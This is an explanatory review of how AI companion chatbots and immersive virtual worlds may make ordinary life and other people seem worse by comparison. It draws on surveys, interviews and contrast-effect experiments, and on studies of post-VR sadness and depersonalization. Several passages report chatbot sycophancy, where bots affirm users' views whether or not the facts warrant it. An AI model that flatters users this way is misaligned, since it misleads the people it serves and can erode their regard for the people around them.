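# Immersive AI companions and virtual worlds that make ordinary life feel worse by comparison

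## What is being claimed, and about which products

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Virtual worlds are computer-generated places that people enter through a screen or headset. Either can be more attentive or more exciting than the people and places around the user. A companion answers at three in the morning, and a game puts its player at the centre of every scene. Some researchers and users suspect that ordinary life then seems worse by comparison. Psychologists call the general pattern, in which people judge a thing as worse when they compare it with something better, a contrast effect.

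*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One of the plainest accounts comes from a 19-year-old man who had spent one to three months with Grok, a general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. He treated Grok as "the perfect model" and people as "imperfect prototypes", and he said that dealing with people now "easily draws out their bad qualities". He considered this a benefit because he thought it helped him judge people better. He still described these comparisons in the present tense, although he had already ended the relationship. Grok had done as he told it, agreeing when he announced that they were going to have an intimate conversation.

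Nobody knows how this man saw people before he started using Grok. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants largely from online communities where people discuss companion apps, so their study can show that such comparisons happen but not how often. Another person makes a similar comparison in a written answer to a US poll, published in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026). That person thinks of AI "as better than a real person" because its words are uplifting.

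### The products

Some companies sell companionship and little else. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines their product as a chatbot with a lasting character and a continuing relationship with the user, unlike a general assistant, which is built around a task. Examples are Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Kindroid. The user picks or writes a character, and the app continues the relationship across conversations. On many of these platforms, the character also sends pictures and takes voice calls.

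The term "AI companion" describes a use as much as a kind of product, because people also turn to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for company, often without planning to. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes many users drifting into social and emotional use within a few days. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and found that the relationships tended to grow out of practical use. Posts ranked highly by a friendly community are a poor guide to harms, but there is no obvious reason they would misrepresent how the relationships began. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their romance with a general chatbot.

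Both kinds of chatbot tend towards sycophancy, affirming users' views and choices whether or not the facts warrant it. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 35% of people who use chatbots for social or personal purposes said their bot sometimes agrees with them too much. A friend who argues back may seem worse by comparison. Users also form parasocial attachments, which are felt bonds with a figure (a singer, a character in a series, an AI) that does not return them as a person would. Because a chatbot can answer, unlike a character in a series, the bond is easier to mistake for a mutual one. One respondent recognized that AI doesn't care about its user, "though it is good at making me feel like it does".

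Virtual worlds work mostly through immersion, the degree to which a system fills the senses or attention and shuts out the surroundings. A virtual reality headset puts a display in front of each eye and redraws the scene as the head turns, so the wearer no longer sees the room. Some people report feeling low after they take it off. A story-driven game on an ordinary screen leaves the room visible but holds players' attention with a plot that depends on their decisions and characters who remember what they chose.

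Artists and programmers build the world of a conventional game in advance, but in the newest, AI-generated worlds, a model produces each new view as the user moves. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind presented in August 2025, could turn a written description into a place that a user could walk around in. It could keep that place consistent for only a few minutes, while a good conventional game can hold a player's interest for hundreds of hours. Generated worlds matter here mainly because they could adapt to one person's tastes, as companions already do, and because the two kinds of product can merge. A language model can supply a game character's dialogue, and a companion can have a body in a virtual reality headset.

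### How many people use them

In June 2026 the market-research firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at one billion monthly app users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Polls of American adults give conflicting figures for AI use. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind these chatbots, in the past week. The Pew Research Center found that 49% use chatbots at all, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Weekly users can't outnumber all users, so the gap must come from how the questions were worded or how each pollster finds respondents. Both polls show fast growth.

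Figures for companionship are even less certain, because they depend on what counts as companionship. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven social or personal purposes, including amusement. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), the poll's methodology statement, explains that YouGov interviewed 1,000 of these people in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. Two thirds of them had used AI to entertain themselves, but only 20% had turned to it when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. That works out to about 5% of adult internet users for loneliness and between 2% and 3% for romance. About 8% consider their chatbot a friend. Quoting the 27% as the share of Americans with an AI companion, in the ordinary sense of the word,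 therefore overstates that share several times over.

The same poll gives a rough split between general chatbots and dedicated apps. Among people in the 27%, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Gemini, for any purpose. Only 8%, or roughly 2% of adult internet users, had used Character.AI, the best-known dedicated platform.

Dedicated apps have relatively few users, but those users spend a lot of time on them. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet DoNews, reports that Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, who spend an average of 75 minutes a day there, but that only about 139,000 of them paid for a subscription. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) links its trouble to computing costs that rise with every conversation. *Character.ai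 loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives December 17 as the deadline for finding a buyer. The platform was still running in mid-October. *Character AI* (2026), a German report from the start of December, says the intimate chats of 21 million users are up for sale.

AI companion use is higher among young people. Gallup surveyed over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In most of the countries, they were more likely to rate the AI's companionship as medium than as high or low. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so it is wrong to picture a generation with only chatbots to talk to.

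*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) found that 15% of young American adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly interacted with a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. It also cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 did so at least monthly. Both figures are far above the 2% to 3% for all adult internet users, though age can explain some of the difference. The two institutes that published the report exist partly to promote marriage and family life, and its introduction is titled "AI Companions and Counterfeit Love". These are reasons to read its interpretation with some care, but not to dismiss the numbers.

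### The claim, and its three parts

Comparison harm occurs when using an immersive or highly responsive system makes ordinary life or other people seem worse. The user must rate his friends, his partner or a quiet evening at home lower than he would have without the system. Someone who found people just as tedious before he started using a chatbot hasn't suffered this harm.

People who worry about companions and virtual worlds often run together three outcomes:

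- **Rating:** the user thinks less of ordinary life or of other people.
- **Time:** the user spends less time in ordinary life. The usual word is displacement, the loss of time or effort that would otherwise have gone to other people or activities.
- **Well-being:** the user is less happy, more anxious or less satisfied with life as a whole.

These can change separately, and in Chen and Hiniker's interviews they do. The Grok user's opinion of people fell, and he called relationships with AI "way better", but he didn't complain about his mood. A 21-year-old woman who used Replika shows nearly the reverse. The AI clearly displaced other activities, since she stopped playing video games and joining calls with her friends, and spent her nights texting it until she fell asleep. But she also said that its pep talks gave her confidence, and that she made many good friends when she started college.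 Her opinion of people doesn't seem to have dropped. She compared the AI unfavorably with people, and ended the relationship because it could discuss a film but had never watched one with her.

The Elon poll supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. Among its companion users, 77% often or sometimes feel better after using AI, and 16% often or sometimes feel worse. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally. Feeling better after a chat is therefore common even among users who prefer friends and family, but it doesn't prove that the chat did them good over a year.

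A lower rating isn't always harmful, either. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that the AI had raised their standards for partners in a way that would keep them out of bad relationships. It is useful to notice that a boyfriend never listens. Higher standards become a problem when no person could meet them, as when a partner is expected to be always available and have no needs of their own. The worrying version of the claim is that a user adopts an impossible standard, then thinks less of the people he knows, sees less of them, and is worse off some months later. A study that measures only one of these steps can't establish the rest.

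### Addiction, loneliness and delusion

Three better-known problems overlap with comparison harm. One is addiction, a loss of control over use. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants called her relationship "an addiction that keeps me coming back", and another, who couldn't stay away for more than a few days, compared it to taking drugs. But a person can crave a chatbot and still think highly of her friends, or, like the Grok user, stop using one and keep making comparisons.

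Loneliness is the distress of having less company, or less close company, than one wants. It often precedes AI use, and several participants turned to AI because they had nobody to talk to. A companion might relieve loneliness while also lowering the user's opinion of other people. A study that measured only loneliness would then count the companion as a success. Each problem can also worsen the other. If an AI leads a person to want more understanding from others, he may feel lonelier with the same friends.

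Comparison harm, unlike delusion, doesn't require a false belief. A user can know that Grok is software and still find his friends dull by comparison. By contrast, four of the 16 participants wondered or firmly believed that the relationship could cross into a shared reality, in this life or after death. One of them, cycling home in tears, heard a noise and stopped to look for his companion behind him.

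### Surveys, randomized trials and effect sizes

Most of the numbers above come from surveys taken at one moment, which can measure how common something is but are poor evidence of what causes it. Willoughby and colleagues found that people who use AI romantic companions have less stable relationships with their human partners. The AI may have made the partner look worse, people in failing relationships may be more likely to seek out an AI, or something else, such as depression, may cause both. Willoughby and colleagues say their data can't settle the direction of causation, and Gallup says the same about its finding that young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier.

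A randomized trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who uses the product. Researchers assign half the participants to talk to a companion every day for a month and give the other half something else to do. With enough people, the two groups start out alike in depression, in the state of their relationships and in anything nobody measured, so if they differ at the end, the companion is the likely cause. But participants know which group they are in and may answer accordingly. Someone assigned a chatbot for four weeks is also very different from someone who chose one, named it and has talked to it every night for two years, so a trial that finds no effect may only show that a month with an assigned bot is harmless.

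Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average). Suppose people rate their satisfaction with their friends from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation is 20 points. If the group without the companion averages 70 and the group with it averages 66, then d = (70 − 66) / 20 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2, the two groups' scores overlap almost entirely. About 58% of the people without the companion score above the average of those with it, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

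A small d can hide a serious effect on some users, because it describes an average. An average drop of 4 points might mean that everybody became slightly less pleased with their friends, or that one user in ten dropped by 40 points and the rest didn't change. Researchers have to look at the individual scores to tell which.

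## How an outstanding experience can lower the value of ordinary ones

Psychologists expected such drops long before companion apps existed. People judge an evening or a friend by comparison with others they have known, not by a fixed standard, so an outstanding experience can make later ones seem worse. Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, called this idea the experience-stretching hypothesis. For example, someone who has dined at a four-star restaurant may enjoy a chocolate bar less.

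### Adaptation level, range and frequency

The oldest relevant theory is adaptation level theory, which the American psychologist Harry Helson developed in the 1940s, partly from experiments in which people judged how heavy weights felt. He proposed that each person has a neutral point, the adaptation level, which is a weighted average of the things in front of them, their surroundings and what they remember. People judge something as heavy or light, or as good or poor, by whether it falls above or below that point. Lifting one very heavy weight raises the neutral point, so the other weights feel lighter.

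Take a person whose last five evenings were worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on some scale of enjoyment. The average is 4, so the evening worth 5 was a good one. Now he has three sessions with an AI companion, each worth 10. The average of all eight experiences is 6.25, and the evening worth 5 is below par, although nothing about it has changed. (Helson averaged logarithms, which puts the neutral point nearer 5.4, but the evening still falls below it.)

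An average hides how the experiences are spread out. Allen Parducci, at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed in the 1960s that people judge the same item differently in two sets that have the same average. His range-frequency theory treats each judgment, J, as a compromise between two comparisons:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's place in the range, measured as its distance from the worst item divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F is the share of the other items that it beats. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts, and a value of 0.5 fits many experiments reasonably well. J runs from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best.

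Before the companion, the evening worth 5 has R = (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. It is better than three of the four other evenings, so F is also 0.75, and so is J. After the three sessions, the best experience is worth 10, and R falls to (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.375. The evening is still better than three others, but there are now seven others, so F falls to about 0.43. With w = 0.5, J is about 0.40.

The same arithmetic shows what happens with fewer or more sessions, if tied sessions share the average of their ranks.

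| Sessions worth 10 | J for the evening worth 5 | Average J, five ordinary evenings | Average J, everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The first session lowers the value of ordinary evenings the most, because it stretches the range. Later sessions lower it further only by pushing those evenings down the ranking. The last column shows that a single peak also lowers the average of the whole set, and Parducci concluded that people may be better off without a pleasure they can have only rarely. But if the peak comes every night, the average rises while the value of ordinary evenings keeps falling. A heavy user of a companion could therefore be more satisfied overall and less satisfied with everything except the companion. The young man who thought of people as "imperfect prototypes" of Grok,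 and had no complaint about his mood, would fit that pattern.

The formula assumes that all these experiences belong to one set, that every session stays at 10, and that memories don't fade. A lower J could mean that the evening was duller or only that the person used the scale more strictly, and the formula can't distinguish between the two.

### The comparison level in relationships

John Thibaut and Harold Kelley applied similar reasoning to relationships in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959). They called the standard a person feels entitled to expect his comparison level. It is roughly an average of the relationships he has had or seen, weighted toward those that come readily to mind. His satisfaction with a relationship is what he gets from it minus that level. If he gets 6 from a friendship and his comparison level is 5, he is content. If months of patient, flattering conversation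 with an AI raise the level to 7, the same friendship leaves him dissatisfied.

Thibaut and Kelley distinguished the comparison level, the standard by which a person judges whether a relationship is satisfying, from the comparison level for alternatives, which reflects what the person could get elsewhere and determines whether they stay. A man in a disappointing marriage will tend to stay if he has no better alternative. An AI companion could raise both levels, because he remembers how well it treated him and can open the app at any hour.

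Simpson, Gangestad and Lerma (1990), in *Perception of Physical Attractiveness*, argued with media figures in mind that an attractive alternative can do harm even when it isn't available. But they also found that people who were dating someone rated models of the opposite sex as less attractive than other people did, which looks like a defense. They asked 204 students to rate magazine advertisements, six of which showed such a model. On a scale from 12 to 84, men who were dating someone gave the models an average of 55.4 for attractiveness, and men who weren't gave them 61.4. The women's averages were 61.3 and 67.5. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation. In a second study, the daters rated older people and people of their own sex as highly as the non-daters did, so they weren't simply harsher judges.

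Researchers can't randomly assign students to be in love, so some other difference between those who were dating and those who weren't may explain the gap. If attachment does make people see alternatives to their partner as less appealing, it gives happy couples some protection against such comparisons. That protection might not extend to chatbots, because a woman who would play down a handsome colleague's appeal may see no reason to do the same with software.

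### Lottery winners, travelers and a piece of chocolate

The best-known evidence that an outstanding experience can make everyday pleasures less enjoyable comes from *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978). Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois state lottery with 22 people from the same neighborhoods and 29 people whom accidents had left paralyzed. Participants rated their general happiness, and how pleasant they found everyday activities such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast, on a scale from 0 to 5. The winners rated the everyday activities lower than the neighbors did, at 3.33 against 3.82, and weren't significantly happier in general, at 4.00 against 3.82.

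The accident victims complicate this explanation. They rated everyday pleasures such as breakfast lower than the neighbors did, at 3.48, though contrast with the accident should have made those pleasures seem better. Brickman and his colleagues suggested that the victims were comparing the present with a rosy memory of life before the accident. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute when its defenders can pick the comparison after seeing the data. The groups were also small, and nobody had interviewed the winners before they won.

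Wealth may dull small pleasures even without an outstanding experience. In 2010 a team of psychologists surveyed 351 employees of the University of Liège in Belgium about savoring, the things people do to prolong or deepen a pleasure, such as giving it their full attention or telling someone about it. Wealthier employees said they savored less, though the relation was weak (a standardized coefficient of −0.17, where 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect inverse relation). The team also put a photograph of a stack of euro bills on randomly chosen questionnaires and a blurred version on the rest. People who saw the clear photograph reported slightly less savoring, with a coefficient of −0.11.

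The same team then showed 40 people in Canada a picture of either money or something neutral, and gave each of them a piece of chocolate. Observers secretly timed how long each person took to eat it and rated how much they seemed to enjoy it, without knowing which picture they had seen. People who had seen money finished in 32 seconds on average, compared with 45 for the others, and their average enjoyment rating was 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.0. The difference in enjoyment is an effect size of about 1.2, and it is hard to believe that a picture of money has such a large effect. An experiment with 40 people detects an effect only if it is large or happens to look large by chance, so the true effect is probably much smaller, if there is one.

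The researchers' explanation is more useful here than their numbers. Nobody in the chocolate experiment had just had a peak experience, but the researchers thought that money reminded people of all the pleasures within their reach, and that this was enough to make them take a small one for granted. If they were right, a companion could make ordinary pleasures less enjoyable even for a user who hasn't opened the app all day, because he knows he can.

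Quoidbach, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *The Price of Abundance*, looked for the same effect in travel. People who had been to many countries showed less inclination than others to savor an upcoming visit to somewhere nice but unremarkable. That could reflect the sort of person who travels a lot, so the researchers also ran an experiment at a popular tourist attraction. They led some visitors to feel well traveled and others less so. Those who felt well traveled spent significantly less time there. A third study found the same result and made some other explanations less likely.

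*Embracing wanderlust*, a later master's thesis at San Francisco State University, describes a series of experiments that used a virtual tour of a Boston attraction. The manipulation made people feel well traveled, but in three further studies that feeling didn't reduce their savoring. A virtual tour offers less to savor than a real place, which might explain the difference. For now, the survey finding about travelers stands, but the claim that feeling well traveled causes the loss is in doubt.

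*The Unforeseen Costs of Extraordinary Experience* (Cooney, Gilbert and Wilson, 2014) found that an extraordinary experience can also leave people feeling excluded. The researchers brought 68 people to a laboratory in groups of four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Share Our “Epic” Moments May Leave Us Feeling Left Out*. In each group, one person watched a highly rated video of a street magician while the other three watched a lower-rated animation, and everyone knew who was watching what. The four then talked for five minutes. Afterwards, the people who had seen the magician felt worse than the others, and the researchers traced this to a feeling of exclusion. Other participants, who only imagined being in the experiment, predicted that the person who saw the magician would talk more and feel better throughout.

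Only 17 people saw the magician, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could operate even if people enjoyed ordinary experiences as much as before. People talk most easily about what they have in common. Friends who have all watched the same series can discuss it the next day, but a user's friends haven't met his AI companion or walked through a virtual world that a model generated for him alone.

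### Centerfolds and love for a partner

A 1989 experiment comes closer than any of these to the worry about AI partners. Douglas Kenrick, Sara Gutierres and Laurie Goldberg showed people in relationships either 16 nude centerfolds or 16 pictures of abstract art, then asked how attracted they were to their partners and how much they loved them. Men who had seen the centerfolds reported loving their partners less than men who had seen the art. Writers on pornography have cited the result ever since, but Lehmiller (2016) pointed out in *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men’s Relationships* that the experiment included only 30 men.

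Rhonda Balzarini and three colleagues repeated Kenrick's experiment three times, with at least 120 men each time. They took his advice on the materials and procedure, and they expected to confirm his finding. But the centerfolds did not lower men's love for their partners or their attraction to them in any of the three experiments, and women showed no effect either.

Balzarini discussed possible reasons why her results differed from Kenrick's in an interview with Dolan (2017), in *Study*. Her participants answered online, while his came to a laboratory. Nude pictures are also far easier to find than they were in 1989, so seeing a few more may no longer make a difference. Finally, the original effect may have been tiny or nonexistent, and a small sample exaggerated it. Kenrick preferred the second explanation. "Maybe the damage has been done," he said, as quoted in IFLScience's *Perhaps Porn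 Doesn't Make Men Fall Out Of Love After All*.

Range-frequency theory gives Kenrick some support. In the example above, the first session worth 10 lowers the evening worth 5 by about 0.26, but the twenty-first would lower it by less than 0.01. Men who have already seen thousands of nudes should therefore hardly respond to 16 more. But men who have seen a lot of pornography should then be less satisfied with their partners than similar men who have seen little, and the evidence for that is thin. In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* describes a meta-analysis that pooled 50 studies and found a correlation between pornography use and satisfaction with relationships of −0.13 for men and −0.01 for women. The correlation for men could also arise because dissatisfied men turn to pornography. The simpler explanation is that Kenrick's result was a fluke in a sample of 30.

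The question remains open because a newer experiment did find an effect. Alicia McLean, a psychologist at the University of Central Oklahoma, randomly assigned 144 adults in relationships to watch half an hour of a pornographic pirate film, an action film about pirates or an animated one. Dolan (2025) reports in *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* that heterosexual men who saw the pornographic film rated their partners as less attractive and desirable than those who saw the other films did. Women and other groups showed no such effect. Half an hour of film is more absorbing than 16 still pictures, which might be why McLean found an effect and Balzarini didn't.

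But about two thirds of McLean's participants were women, so on average no more than 16 men saw each film, and not all of them were heterosexual. Her earlier conference abstract, *Do Straight Men Ruin Everything?* (Limke-McLean, 2023), describes a different pattern, in which viewers of pornography differed from viewers of the action film but not from viewers of the animation. It also reports that the results changed when she analyzed only heterosexual men. An effect that appears in one small subgroup needs to be tested in a new experiment, with the subgroup chosen in advance.

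### People expect more contrast than they feel

Contrast may be hard to detect in experiments because people feel it mostly when they think about an experience, and much less while having it. Novemsky and Ratner (2003), in *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs about Hedonic Contrast*, had people eat jellybeans in different orders. People expected to enjoy a mediocre jellybean more after a bad one than after a good one, but the order made no such difference when they ate them.

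In *Consuming experience*, Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) used five experiments with potato chips to work out when this happens. Gilbert had named the experience-stretching hypothesis, and these experiments are some of the best evidence of its limits. Some Harvard students ate the chips and rated their enjoyment, while others only imagined eating them and predicted their enjoyment. The chips were paired with a better food, usually chocolate, or a worse one, usually sardines. In the first three experiments, the other food came before the chips, came after them, or was just in the room. Each time, the predictors expected chocolate to make the chips less enjoyable, but the eaters enjoyed the chips about equally whether the other food was better or worse.

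The last two experiments varied how easily people could make the comparison. The table sets them beside the first.

| Rival food | Predicted enjoyment of chips (better rival / worse rival) | Actual enjoyment (better rival / worse rival) |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate or sardines, eaten first | 75 / 115 | 97 / 94 |
| Better or worse chips, eaten first | 83 / 86 | 75 / 99 |
| Chocolate or sardines on the table, one chip every 15 seconds | 72 / 109 | 100 / 89 |
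| Chocolate or sardines on the table, one chip every 45 seconds | 79 / 105 | 75 / 108 |

Eaters did feel contrast when the alternative was another kind of chip, or when they had to wait 45 seconds between chips. Morewedge and colleagues argue that comparing two things takes attention, because a person has to hold both in mind and find something they have in common, and that eating at a normal pace uses up this attention. A similar alternative is easier to compare, and a slower pace leaves more attention for comparing. People who are only imagining the chips have attention to spare, so they compare freely and assume they will do the same when they eat.

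These experiments also have weaknesses. Each group in the last two had only about 12 to 15 people. In all five, the crucial statistical test gave a p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect) between 0.026 and 0.05, just under the usual cutoff. A solid effect would normally produce some much smaller values among five, so the experiments need repeating with larger samples. The researchers also acknowledge that eating may absorb people more than, for example, being satisfied with a salary does. People have dinner with a boyfriend, but they also think about him at other times, such as on the bus, when they have plenty of attention left for comparisons.

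People can also misremember whether they felt a contrast. Shortly after eating, Novemsky and Ratner's participants correctly remembered that they had felt none. In another of the experiments, after a long delay, people recalled a contrast they had never felt, unless they had paid attention to their enjoyment at the time. When a user says months later that an AI made conversations with friends seem flat, he may be describing what happened or what he assumes must have happened. Researchers can't tell which from interviews about past relationships with an AI, but they could from ratings that people give during the conversations.

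### When contrast should appear

If contrast depends on attention, it should be weakest when ordinary life absorbs the user. Someone laughing at dinner with friends has little attention left for his chatbot. Contrast should be strongest when he is bored, such as during an evening with nothing planned or a friend's long story. Texting may be the worst case, because a friend's messages appear on the same phone as the AI's and in much the same form, which makes them easy to compare. The friend may also take hours to reply, which gives the user more time to make the comparison. A walk to the shops has far less in common with fighting a dragon in virtual reality, so it should suffer less from the comparison.

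How people categorize things also matters. In experiments with drinks and pictures of birds, very good examples lowered people's ratings of the ordinary ones that followed. The drop was much smaller when the experimenters said that the good and ordinary examples belonged to different categories. A user who regards his chatbot as a clever toy has little reason to compare his sister unfavorably with it. But the man who called Grok "the perfect model" had put it in the same category as people.

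Experiencing something better probably does more harm than hearing about it. *Disconfirmed Hedonic Expectations Produce Perceptual Contrast, Not Assimilation* (2004) notes that contrast is the usual result when people have experienced the better examples themselves. Labels and advertising usually lead to assimilation, in which a judgment moves toward what people expected, although the paper's experiments show that labels can also produce contrast. So a month with an AI companion should lower a user's opinion of his friends more than a month of seeing advertisements for one.

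Comparisons with other people can strengthen a contrast too. Morewedge (2019), in *Hedonic Contrast Effects Are Larger When Comparisons Are Social*, found that a missed alternative affects people's happiness with a food or a wage more when someone else gets it. Someone with an AI companion receives both the AI's attention and his friends' himself, so this added effect should usually be absent.

Expecting an ordinary experience to disappoint by comparison can do harm even when it wouldn't, because people choose what to do based on what they expect. A man who has spent the afternoon with an AI companion may assume that dinner with friends will be dull, and stay home. He would probably enjoy the dinner about as much as he used to, but because he doesn't go, he doesn't learn that his assumption was wrong.

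## Low mood and feelings of unreality after leaving a game or virtual world

In late 2016 the designer Tobias van Schneider published a blog post about how he felt after using a virtual reality (VR) headset. He had been playing with Tilt Brush, a Google program for painting in the air, where he could rotate the clouds with a flick of the wrist. After he took the headset off, he felt sad and disappointed. The sky seemed less colorful, and he often ended up staring at a wall. He called this "post-VR sadness". In *Virtual Reality Can Leave You With an Existential Hangover*, Searles (2016) describes finding dozens of similar stories on forums for VR users. Some people felt fuzzy and dreamlike for a while, and others felt detached for days or weeks.

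Van Schneider's sadness is an example of post-immersion dysphoria, sadness, emptiness or flatness after leaving a game, virtual world or similar experience. Other users described depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from oneself, or derealization, a feeling that one's surroundings are unreal. The game developer Lee Vermeulen was talking to a coworker after a headset demonstration in 2014 when part of his mind "couldn't exactly be sure" that the demonstration was over. He felt a dread that he could get rid of only by walking around or touching things.

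These feelings can occur without comparison harm. A person can find his kitchen unreal without thinking it worse than the game, or be sad that a game is over and still enjoy his dinner. Van Schneider's remark about the sky would be an example of comparison harm if he was comparing it with a sky he could repaint, but derealization can also make the world look drab without any comparison. His account fits comparison better than derealization, because the physical strangeness usually faded within an hour or two while the sadness stayed, and a realistic shooting game left him anxious, not disappointed. But he was interpreting his feelings from memory, and people sometimes remember contrasts they never felt.

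### Headsets and feelings of unreality

Forum users looking for an explanation often cited a 2010 study by the clinical psychologist Frederick Aardema and his colleagues. Thirty people filled in questionnaires before and after a virtual reality session. Afterwards they reported more dissociation (detachment from oneself or reality) and a weaker sense of being present in the actual world. Dissociation increased more in people already prone to it or easily immersed. Aardema told Searles that the effects were mild, on the level of "I see things around me differently than usual".

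The study compared people only with themselves an hour earlier, so it can't show how much of the change came from the headset. Warnings about VR have still cited it for years. *Ethical Challenges of Virtual Reality Technology Interventions for the Vulnerabilities of Patients* cites a 30-person study alongside the suggestion that heavy users may begin to experience the real world and their own bodies as unreal. Mild symptoms in 30 people after one session are weak support for a claim about heavy users.

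*Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (Dolan, 2022) describes an experiment by Carina Peckmann, Niclas Braun and four colleagues. They randomly assigned 80 healthy people to play the fantasy game Skyrim for half an hour, either in a headset or on an ordinary computer screen. Everyone answered a questionnaire about depersonalization and derealization just before playing, just after, one day later and one week later. The researchers found that symptoms rose only directly after play. The rise occurred in both groups and was larger in the headset group, but symptoms stayed below the level that would concern a clinician.

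The rise also occurred in the screen group. A monitor doesn't interfere with balance or hide the player's hands, so something else, perhaps absorption in the game, must have caused part of the effect. The later results are reassuring about the average player, but less so about unusual ones. With about 40 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a lasting difference smaller than roughly half a standard deviation, or a severe reaction in one user out of several hundred. Braun also noted that the trial covered a single game and excluded the people most likely to be at risk, such as those with an anxiety disorder.

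Many headset owners also use VR for much longer than half an hour. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023), in *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, surveyed 754 VR users about the previous six months. They found no linear relation between hours of use and feelings of unreality. Symptoms were more common among newer users, younger women, and people who played in longer sessions or felt more strongly that the virtual body was their own.

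Newer users may have more symptoms because the brain gets used to the headset over time. Or the people whom VR upset most may have given it up, leaving experienced users who tolerate it well. A survey of current users can't distinguish between these explanations. Its results do suggest that ordinary VR use is unlikely to leave most people with lasting symptoms, as Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann concluded, though both researchers also called for research on the exceptions.

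In *Immersive Virtual Reality Gameplay Alters Embodiment, Time Perception, and States of Consciousness*, De Pisapia, Polo and Signorelli (2026) had 72 people who were new to VR play the same part of the game Half-Life: Alyx for 35 minutes. A third played at a desktop computer, a third in a headset, and a third in a headset while walking on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Depersonalization was higher with the headset than at the desktop (d = 0.79), and adding the treadmill made almost no difference (d = 0.82 against the desktop). These effects are large, but they are poor evidence of distress because the questionnaire measured "positive depersonalization", a pleasant loosening of the sense of self. A similar result for derealization was not statistically significant after correction for testing many scales.

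De Pisapia and colleagues asked these questions only once, right after the game, so nobody knows how the players felt beforehand or how long the feeling lasted. Of the 37 people who started in the plain headset condition, 11 stopped early because of motion sickness, compared with none of the 25 at the desktop. If the people who stopped would also have felt the most unreal, the experiment underestimated the effect.

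Some headset sessions leave people feeling better. In *Novel Virtual Reality Intervention for Stress Reduction Among Patients*, Makaroff, Van and colleagues (2025) had 20 people with heart disease, or at risk of it, watch slowly changing colored patterns in a headset for half an hour. Their median anxiety score, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell from 31 to 24, and their average heart rate fell by six beats a minute. The study had no control group, so half an hour of lying back in a quiet room might have had the same effect. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that taking off a headset always leaves people feeling low.

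At the other extreme, *Body-technology interfaces* proposes a "virtual depersonalization disorder", in which people still feel estranged from their bodies after using an avatar (a virtual body) and find the physical world "less vivid" than the virtual one. This is close to ordinary life feeling worse by comparison. The disorder is not an established diagnosis, and the short trials above can't show whether anyone has it.

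### Emptiness after finishing a game

Many players describe a slump after finishing a long story game on an ordinary screen, without a headset. They call it post-game depression. In *What is the post-game depression?*, Klimczyk (2023) collected written accounts, mostly from players of two games that people already discussed in connection with the feeling. In Disco Elysium, the player is a detective with a drinking problem, and in Telltale's The Walking Dead, the player protects a girl from zombies. Of the 35 accounts detailed enough to analyze, 22 came from people who said they had experienced post-game depression and 13 from people who said they hadn't. Because of how Klimczyk chose the games and found the players, these numbers don't measure how common it is.

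Some of the 22 described what Klimczyk calls media anhedonia, an inability to get pleasure from other games, films or series. For some, it lasted months. A 19-year-old wrote of "a void that can't be filled" because nothing he had found compared with the game. A 36-year-old said that Disco Elysium had made him realize he was wasting his time on "inferior pieces of art". Both were comparing the game with other entertainment, not with people or places.

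Other accounts read more like mourning. A 20-year-old wrote that parting from a character was "like saying goodbye to a loved one". Several players regretted that they could never again play the game for the first time, and one blamed the sudden return to a life where he had to think about other things.

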